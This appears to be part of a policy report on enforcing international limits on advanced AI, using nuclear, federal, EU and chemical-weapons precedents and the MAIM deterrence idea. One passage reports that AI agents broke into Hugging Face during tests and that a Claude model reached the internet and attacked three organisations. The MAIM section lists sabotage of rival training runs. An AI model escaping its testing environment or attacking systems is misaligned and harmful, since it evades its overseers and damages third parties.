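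The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an unequal bargain. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help other countries acquire any and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

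Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The inspectors aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites, but only in countries that accept it.

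The IAEA cannot close a plant or arrest anybody. If its 35-member board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, the board reports the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The NPT is thus an agreement among sovereign states that depends on the kind of inspection Oppenheimer and the other consultants had considered hopeless.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably succeeded in part because it did not require the strongest states to give anything up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping the weapon away from everyone else. If an AI treaty required a similar balance, two rivals might have to build the systems it was meant to prevent before they could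 agree to it.

### Nine nuclear powers

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. They are the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, three that never joined it (India, Pakistan and Israel) and North Korea, which withdrew from it. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty only partly explains this record, because American protection and pressure also persuaded allies such as South Korea to stop their programmes. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five recognised powers has disarmed.

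North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and it refused to let them search two suspicious sites. The US government considered bombing its main reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea, and negotiated a freeze instead. The deal collapsed, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the cheating more than a decade earlier, but other states had no way to stop it that they considered acceptable.

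Governments used both sanctions and negotiation to try to restrain Iran's nuclear program. After the discovery of secret nuclear facilities, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment, the process of raising the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typical of weapons.

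On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The Security Council had not authorised either attack. The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025 the IAEA still could not verify where all the uranium was.

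Iran also provided a test of Baruch's idea of punishment without a veto. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal let any participating power restore the old sanctions, and no permanent member could block this. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. Russia and China called the move illegal and refused to recognise it, and the Council had no way to make them comply even though they could not veto the sanctions' return.

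### How closely AI resembles the bomb

The comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful for some features of AI than for others.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Which is easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Uranium, mined in many countries | Advanced chips, made in very few factories | AI, for now |
| Visible sites | Large plants, and test explosions that others can detect | Large data centres, but small ones look ordinary | Nuclear weapons |
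| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, still unproven in 1946 | Uses throughout the economy | Nuclear weapons |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Nuclear weapons |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A finished model costs almost nothing to copy | Nuclear weapons |
| Speed | Slow enough for a treaty 23 years after the first bomb to be useful | New abilities appear within months | Nuclear weapons |
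| Danger to the owner | Accidents and enemy retaliation | Possibly also the system itself | AI, if leaders believe in the danger |

The nuclear analogy is strongest for chips, since an authority could watch a few factories more easily than all the world's uranium. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous system needs, whereas no comparable progress has let states make bombs from a tiny fraction of the material they once needed. A thief who steals a model, unlike one who steals a bomb, can also run as many copies as the available chips allow, so control of the factories would come too late.

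Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle than it appears in the table. A government can regulate or take over companies on its own territory, and the United States already had private contractors running bomb plants in the 1940s. The civilian value of advanced chips is a bigger obstacle. A country that gave them up today would harm businesses that already depend on them, whereas a country that handed over its uranium in 1946 would have given up a hope of cheap electricity.

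States also have different reasons for restraint with nuclear weapons and with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can strike back after any attack, while the value of better AI has no obvious limit. A state could therefore feel safe with a few hundred warheads but never with second-best AI. But no government expected its own bombs to turn against it, so states that feared losing control of a superintelligence would have a stronger shared interest in a ban than states had in 1946.

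### What researchers take from the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of these stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. In one of the more hopeful works, Baker concludes that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

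Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what will not work, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for new technologies. But Hatz's review probably makes the analogy look more fruitful than it is, because it excludes works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI.

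### Encouragement or warning

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI and presents the nuclear record as encouraging. Eighty years after the first bomb, there has been no large nuclear war, and even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on superintelligence that states would enforce by military action if necessary, and they cite the American strike on Iran as a precedent. They add that another eighty years might be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

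Others see the nuclear precedent as a warning. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its apparent purpose of preserving American dominance, and warn that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, says the plan shows how strongly states resist giving up sovereignty, even for humanity's benefit. It finds more hope in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, in which the two superpowers agreed to limit their missiles while remaining rivals.

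The warning is more convincing when applied to a world authority, which the nuclear powers never accepted. Partial enforcement slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but nine countries still have them. That may be tolerable for a weapon whose owners can deter one another. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a single superintelligence would kill everyone, so on their view enforcement could not allow even one exception. The strike on Iran is also a weak precedent for action against the leading AI powers, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

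The best reply from advocates of international AI control is that leaders would have different motives. Stalin wanted the bomb because he expected it to make his country safer, whereas a leader who expected superintelligence to kill its makers would have no reason to cheat. But governments would have to share that expectation. In 1946 they knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and still could not agree on who should give up what first.

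## Federations, the European Union and UN coercion as precedents

The nuclear treaties bind governments and leave any punishment to other governments. Some unions of states have gone further and enforced common rules inside their members' territory. The UN has also helped disarm Iraq and Syria, which wanted to keep their weapons. In each case, enforcement depended on whom the rules bound and who was willing to back them with force.

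### A congress that could only ask

From 1781 to 1789, the thirteen American states were united under the Articles of Confederation, which gave Congress no power to tax. Congress decided how much money it needed and asked each state to collect a share. The states had a legal duty to meet these requests, called requisitions, but Congress could do nothing to a state that ignored one.

In 1781 and 1782, near the end of the war with Britain, the states paid roughly 50% of what Congress requested, according to Financial History (2017). Between September 1782 and June 1786, Congress asked for about $12 million and received about $3.5 million, or 29%, partly in certificates instead of coin. In its last requisition, in 1786, it asked for $3.8 million and collected $663, according to Johnson's *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (2005). Samuel Osgood, one of the officials who ran the Treasury, wrote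 to John Adams that November that the states did not pay enough even for the civil government, which needed no more than $100,000 a year.

Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, found that the states had enough money to fund a national army. The rebellion, an armed uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts in 1786, gave the states a common interest in having one. But each state gained from an army whether or not it paid, and, as the Virginian politician Edmund Randolph complained, each used the others' expected failure to pay as an excuse for its own. Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, concludes that the system gave states no reason to contribute.

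*An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) uses wartime records of the troops each state supplied to examine why the American states contributed as much as they did. It finds that states generally contributed more when the army was protecting their own interests. Countries in an AI treaty might likewise pay for inspections of their rivals and neglect the rest.

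Congress tried to secure its own revenue by asking for an import duty in 1781 and again in 1783. Each proposal needed the consent of all thirteen states. Rhode Island refused the first, and New York prevented the second from taking effect.

### Hamilton's case for binding persons

In *The Federalist 15*, a December 1787 newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that Congress's basic mistake was to make laws for state governments instead of for individual people.

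He argues that a law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice. A government can impose a penalty through courts or through military force. Courts can punish a person, but no court can arrest a state, so a ruling against a state that refuses to obey "can only be carried into execution by the sword". A union that makes laws only for its member governments must therefore either tolerate each breach or go to war over it.

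*The Federalist 16* argues that if the union used force, a large offender would win over some of its neighbours or call in a foreign power, and the first such war would probably break up the union. Hamilton thought it more likely that the obedient states would decline to fight and stop paying too. They would also struggle to tell when force was justified, because a state that had not paid could always claim that it was unable to. A government that failed to find a secret data centre on its territory could make the same claim.

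Hamilton's remedy was for the union to act on citizens directly, through its own courts and officials. He expected states to resist this too, but thought they would find it much harder. A state can defeat a measure by doing nothing if the union relies on state legislatures to carry it out, but if the union's officials deal with citizens themselves, the state has to obstruct them openly. Hamilton expected judges and the public to take the union's side.

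### What the Constitution changed

The US Constitution let Congress tax people, regulate trade between the states and raise an army without asking state governments. It also created federal courts and required state judges to put federal law above state law. Cooter and Siegel's *Collective Action Federalism* interprets the list of Congress's powers as mostly a response to problems the states could not solve by acting separately.

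Revenue rose immediately. From 1789 to 1791 the new government collected about $4.4 million, nearly all of it in customs duties that merchants paid at the ports. The states and their people were almost the same as in 1786, so comparing the two periods comes fairly close to isolating the effect of taxing persons instead of governments. The comparison is imperfect because trade was also recovering and an import duty is easier to collect than a tax on farms.

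*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* disputes the usual lesson and treats Congress's difficulty in raising money as a benefit. A central government that has to ask its members for money is easier to restrain. People who fear a world authority might want to fund it this way, but its members could then withhold money whenever they objected to its decisions.

The federal government still needed force to uphold laws that applied directly to individuals. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked federal officials over a tax on whiskey, and President Washington called up about 13,000 militiamen from four states to restore order. The government was acting against individuals, Pennsylvania did not take their side, and the revolt collapsed with hardly any fighting.

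In 1860 and 1861 eleven states left the union to protect slavery. Hamilton had counted on judges and citizens to stop a state from defying federal law, but most white Southerners supported secession, and the federal judge in Charleston resigned the day after Abraham Lincoln won the presidential election. The union then had to fight its own members, which Hamilton had hoped to avoid, though he had admitted that no form of government could always prevent such a break-up. The seceding states had less than a third of the country's people and far less than a third of its industry. The union won, but more than 600,000 soldiers died across both sides. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that no state could leave on its own decision.

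### Coal, steel and European law

In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Both countries needed these materials to make weapons, and Schuman hoped that pooling them would make another war between the countries materially impossible. Today's plans to control AI through chips rest on a similar idea.

Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951. Its executive, the High Authority, raised its own income through a levy on coal and steel production, so it did not depend on requisitions from member states. It could demand information from companies and fine them up to 1% of their annual turnover if they withheld it or lied. National authorities had to collect the fines without reconsidering whether the companies deserved them.

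The High Authority was much weaker against governments. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, it asked the member states to let it declare a crisis and limit production. They refused, and each dealt with its own mines. An authority that can fine companies may still be unable to act when member governments object.

The Community's court, which later became the Court of Justice of the European Union, greatly strengthened European law with two rulings. In 1963 it ruled that Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch company that had paid a higher import duty than a European treaty allowed, could rely on the treaty against the Dutch government in a Dutch court. Lawyers call this direct effect. In 1964, in a case that began with an unpaid Italian electricity bill, the court ruled that European law prevails over conflicting national law, a principle known as supremacy.

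With both rules in place, citizens can sue their own government in national courts for breaking European law. The government must then defy its own courts to keep breaking the law, which is the arrangement Hamilton wanted. Several national courts accept supremacy only within limits, but judges routinely apply it in ordinary cases.

The court can also fine governments. Member states gave it this power in a treaty that came into force in 1993, and it first imposed a fine in 2000, nearly half a century after the Coal and Steel Community began. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a body that could discipline judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, deducted the fines, which came to more than €500 million, from EU funds due to Poland. Poland replaced the body in 2022, but the court only halved the daily fine.

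The dispute with Poland was about the courts that enforce EU law. Direct effect works because national judges will rule against their own governments, so a government that controls its judges can stop it from working. An AI authority that relied on national courts would have the same problem in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party.

Large EU members have obeyed on small matters but avoided penalties on bigger ones. In 2005 the European Court of Justice ordered France to pay €20 million for failing to stop the sale of undersized fish, plus about €58 million for each further six months of delay. In 2003, after France and Germany broke the EU's limit on government deficits, the other members' finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to penalties.

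A member can also leave. The United Kingdom voted to do so in 2016, gave formal notice in 2017 and left in January 2020. The EU did not try to force it to stay. British companies still have to follow European rules when they sell in Europe, but the EU has no say over what they do at home. This is tolerable for an ordinary market rule, but a country that left an AI agreement could build the system that the agreement forbade in its own territory.

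### The AI Act's first test

The EU now has such powers over AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), restrict their sale or withdraw them from the European market, and fine the companies that provide them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

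OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the Act.

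Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation or fined anyone.

The outcome is uncertain partly because the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers the incidents, since they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. If the exemption does protect internal tests, the Commission will have little power over a dangerous model until a company wants to sell it, which may be too late. The Act also excludes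 AI used purely for military or national security purposes.

Even a large fine would show only limited authority. No single EU country can veto the Commission's decision, so its power is supranational inside Europe. But both companies are American, and the Commission's power over them depends on their wanting European customers. They could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training in the United States. The American government may also retaliate on their behalf. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs.

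### The disarmament of Iraq

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under the supervision of a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. A trade embargo would stay in place until Iraq complied.

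The UN inspectors in Iraq had wider rights than any treaty had given earlier inspectors. They could go anywhere without notice and take documents away. They supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to recover papers about the nuclear programme, but released the team after the Security Council demanded it.

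Iraq nevertheless hid its biological weapons programme for four years. Inspectors became suspicious because it had imported dozens of tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons, and it revealed more that August after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Supply records and a defector exposed what years of site visits had missed, which supports the plans for chip registries and whistleblower protection.

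The United States and Britain supplied most of the force. After Iraq obstructed inspections again, they bombed it for four days in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the attack and did not return until November 2002, when American troops were gathering for an invasion. Russia, China and France had by then lost patience with the sanctions, which had caused great hardship for ordinary Iraqis. Reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for its own spying had also damaged trust in the inspectors.

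After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, their own search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could never prove it. The inspections had worked better than most governments realised, but they did not prevent the war. A country accused of keeping a copy of a forbidden AI model would be equally unable to prove that it had none.

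### The chemical weapons treaty and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is closer to what an AI treaty might look like. It has 193 members, bans a class of weapons for strong and weak states alike, and lets inspectors visit private chemical plants. Al Ramiah and colleagues name it as a model for their plan to limit compute. Members must pass criminal laws that apply the ban to everyone on their territory, so the treaty reaches individuals, though only through their own governments. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which cannot arrest anyone.

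By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, including the American and Russian stockpiles. No nuclear disarmament effort has achieved as much. But both powers had nuclear weapons and had come to see their chemical ones as an expensive burden.

The convention also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No government has ever used this right, perhaps because it would have to reveal what its spies knew and could expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

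Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of force. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb the forces of President Bashar al-Assad. Russia, Assad's ally, agreed with the United States on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead, and the Security Council endorsed it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which were out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea.

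Syria's compliance weakened as the threat faded. Its forces used chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 they killed about 90 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed its extension. Without the Council's approval, the United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017 and joined Britain and France in striking chemical weapons sites in 2018. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said it had information on more than 100 undeclared sites that might have been involved in the programme.

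Russia was harder to coerce. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Six months later a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union nearly killed a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, and its allies expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions, but nobody could search Russian laboratories without Russia's consent.

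### The cases side by side

| Case | Whom the rules bound | Who inspected | Who compelled | Could a member leave? | Did anyone compel a great power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States under the Articles | State governments | No one | No one | The Articles gave no way out | No |
| United States under the Constitution | Persons and states | Federal officials | Federal courts and troops | No, as the Civil War settled | No outside power was a member, but the union defeated eleven of its own states |
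| European Union | Companies, persons and states | The Commission and national regulators | National courts; the Commission by withholding funds | Yes | Fines against France, on a minor matter |
| UN and Iraq | One defeated state | UNSCOM and the IAEA | Sanctions by UN members; American and British bombing | No | No |
| Chemical weapons treaty | States, which must pass laws for persons | The OPCW | In Syria, American threats and Russian pressure | Yes, after 90 days' notice | No |

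Inspectors were useful in every case that had them, but their reports did not make states obey. Where members' own courts would apply the shared law, as in most of the EU, a small central body could enforce a great deal without an army. Elsewhere, a stronger power had to threaten the offender and maintain the threat.

An AI authority could copy the European method by licensing companies directly, funding itself with a levy on advanced chips and letting any citizen sue a government that failed to enforce the limits. This would work best against companies in countries with independent courts, including the United States if its government cooperated. If a government were determined to build a forbidden system, the authority would face the choice Hamilton described. American threats could influence Iraq and Syria, but nobody could safely threaten the United States or China in the same way.

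### Why successful unions may mislead

The unions that people study are mostly the ones that lasted, and they began in unusual conditions. The American states had just fought Britain together, shared a language and feared European powers on their borders. Switzerland became a federal state in 1848, a year after the larger side won a civil war. Prussia united Germany largely by defeating Austria and its German allies. Australia's colonies joined peacefully in 1901, but nearly all their voters were British subjects with a common language. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that federations arise when politicians face a military threat or see a chance to expand, though later scholars have questioned whether this fits every case.

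Western Europe in 1951 was unusual too. Its governments feared the Soviet Union and had American troops to protect them. West Germany was still under Allied occupation and had few other ways to regain its standing. So these six countries' acceptance of a High Authority is weak evidence that fully independent rivals would accept one.

The sample should also include failed unions. The West Indies Federation lasted from 1958 to 1962 and broke up after Jamaica voted to leave. Egypt and Syria formed a single state in 1958, but Syria left after three years. Other proposed unions never formed. In 1939 the American journalist Clarence Streit proposed a federal union of the leading democracies, modeled on the United States. The idea had supporters in the US Congress for decades, during which the democracies faced first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union. But the convention that Congress finally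 approved in 1960 produced little more than a call for closer cooperation.

The UN's record has a similar bias, because the Security Council imposes disarmament only on countries that no permanent member chooses to protect. Its successes are therefore little evidence of how a stronger state would respond. Hamilton noticed the same pattern in past and contemporary confederacies, which had rarely tried to coerce any except their weaker members.

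A world union would have no foreign enemy to hold it together. Uncontrolled AI might unite governments if they feared it more than they feared one another. But while the American states had nothing to gain from being invaded, the United States and China each expect AI to make them stronger, and either might decide to accept the risk.

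## Several rival blocs, or joint rule by two powers

Unlike a world union, several smaller unions would each have foreign rivals to hold them together, so supranational authority might develop in a few separate blocs. The European Union is already a loose bloc of this kind. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Such partnerships do not normally let one country command the others, so they are at most the beginning of a bloc.

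### Fewer parties, larger rivals

If every pair among two hundred states needed its own agreement on AI, states would have to negotiate 19,900 agreements. Five blocs would need ten, and two blocs would need one. Inside each bloc, a common authority could search buildings and license companies where a sovereign government might now refuse to allow it.

In the weakest-link calculation, the yearly risk fell from 18.3% with ten capable states to 5.9% with three. But most states cannot build dangerous AI today, so merging them into blocs would do little to reduce the number that can. If only the United States and China can build it, forming a bloc around each still leaves two capable parties.

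Blocs could also make a race more hostile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five states with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% chance of disaster as two blocs with an enmity of 1 (taking *µ* as 1). Merging the five states into two blocs would therefore not reduce the risk if it raised enmity by that much.

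A bloc would have more money, chips and engineers than any single member, so it could attempt projects too large for any one of them. It would also have fewer rivals, and states care more about a rival's gains when there are few rivals. If a bloc broke an agreement, only the other blocs could punish it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Without an authority above them, blocs might still restrain one another by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

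A state that tries to build superintelligence first endangers every other state, because it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and a state that expects them to succeed gains little by starting. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI powers are already in this position, and that if they all recognise this, deterrence doesn't need a lengthy treaty.

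They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developers may not realise that anyone attacked them.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
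4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because Iran later enriched uranium to much higher levels.

MAIM has three main conditions. The first two, named in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), are that each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The third is controlled escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what they would attack and how, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of a data centre for the start of a general war.

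They also suggest ways to maintain these conditions. States could build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could admit inspectors, perhaps including AI systems that reported only whether a site was breaking the rules. They could also give several governments a joint off-switch.

States would also need to leave their data centres vulnerable, much as the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could still sabotage it during construction.

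MAIM works only against leaders who care about the consequences, so its supporters also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. If the strongest powers enforced these chip restrictions together, MAIM would begin to resemble joint rule.

### Where deterrence might fail

Nuclear deterrence lets a state wait until after an attack to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state must act before its rival finishes, so it needs to know how close the rival is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A secret cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

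It is also unclear which projects would justify an attack. AI may improve through many small steps, none alarming enough to risk a war. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also run services for hospitals and banks. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would show which data centres were harmless. A government with nothing to hide would probably accept inspections, but one close to a decisive lead might prefer to risk sabotage.

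In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing because deterrence would slow both sides. But they worry that the largest projects could become very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they do not have to use missiles. They also want AI companies to protect their models from theft, but that protection would keep out many saboteurs too. The two aims are partly compatible, since a company can guard its software well and still depend on exposed power lines. But as better algorithms let developers use smaller sites, there will be fewer large, obvious targets of this kind.

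Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, after which AI development could continue more safely. If that is right, MAIM is mainly a way to gain time for an agreement.

### A version with many sovereign states

A 2026 proposal would extend MAIM to many countries. It starts from the worry that two states with equally good AI systems would still compete, because each would gain by automating its economy, army and government faster than the other, even if that meant less human oversight.

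The proposal would therefore put most of the compute used for frontier AI under one international organisation, at a few secure, remote sites. The organisation would develop safe systems there, and its members could use these systems for approved purposes under supervision. Its executive would resemble the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, so it could decide quickly. Quotas might later give populous and poorer countries a larger share of the compute.

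The organisation could enforce its rules by denying a violator access to its best models, then to all its advanced models, and finally to general computing power. Each harsher step would require a larger majority. Separately, perhaps 30% of the members, voting together, could switch off dangerous computing anywhere, including the organisation's own. In an extreme case, a single country could bomb a computing site, which is one reason to build such sites far from cities.

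This would be a world authority for AI alone, and its members would keep their weapons as a safeguard against tyranny. Those weapons would also protect members that broke the rules, since nobody could safely coerce a member that had nuclear missiles. The low voting threshold would stop a majority from shielding a dangerous project, but in an organisation of 90 members it would also give China and its 28 AI partners enough votes to switch off a harmless one.

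This proposal would put most of the world's frontier compute in a few places, whereas the 1946 plan for atomic energy would have spread dangerous plants among several countries. Concentrating the compute would make it easier to inspect, but a host government could seize a large part of it at once. The other members would then depend on off-switches that still need research.

Under the proposal, France, the United Kingdom, the EU or other willing countries could start a coalition and announce when they might intervene against projects outside it. This could give weaker countries some influence. But if they threatened to attack American or Chinese data centres, they would start the kind of confrontation the organisation is supposed to prevent, and neither power would be likely to believe them.

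### What two powers could impose on the rest

The United States and China could instead agree to police everyone else. They have most of the world's AI compute, so they could deny most other countries the chips needed for a frontier project. Smuggling would become harder if both governments tried to stop it. They could also shut a defiant country's companies out of the world's two largest economies, and use force if the country was weak.

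Two powers ruling jointly would still face limits. They would have to persuade or force Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cooperate, because essential parts of the chip supply are there. Seven countries besides these two powers have nuclear weapons, and attacking any of them could be disastrous.

Other countries object that this arrangement could keep them inferior forever. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty barred most of its members from having nuclear weapons, but they could still develop other technologies and grow rich. If only the United States and China were allowed superintelligence, they might gain a permanent lead in medicine, industry and arms. The two powers would keep most of the benefits, even though every country would share the danger of losing control of the technology.

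They could promise the others money, technology or protection, but nobody could make them keep such promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom gave it security assurances in return. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

The objection is much weaker if the two powers also stop building dangerous systems. Other countries would still be behind, but the gap would grow more slowly or stop growing. They might well prefer this to an unrestrained race, which most of them would lose.

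### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic matters, such as what counts as a frontier model.

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published the results. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House wrote that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) still calls it AI. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis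 communication as soon as possible.

Some people compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, separately insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

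The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own position rather than a joint commitment. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

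The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This is the meeting's best-known result, but the passage on AI in Xinhua's account does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

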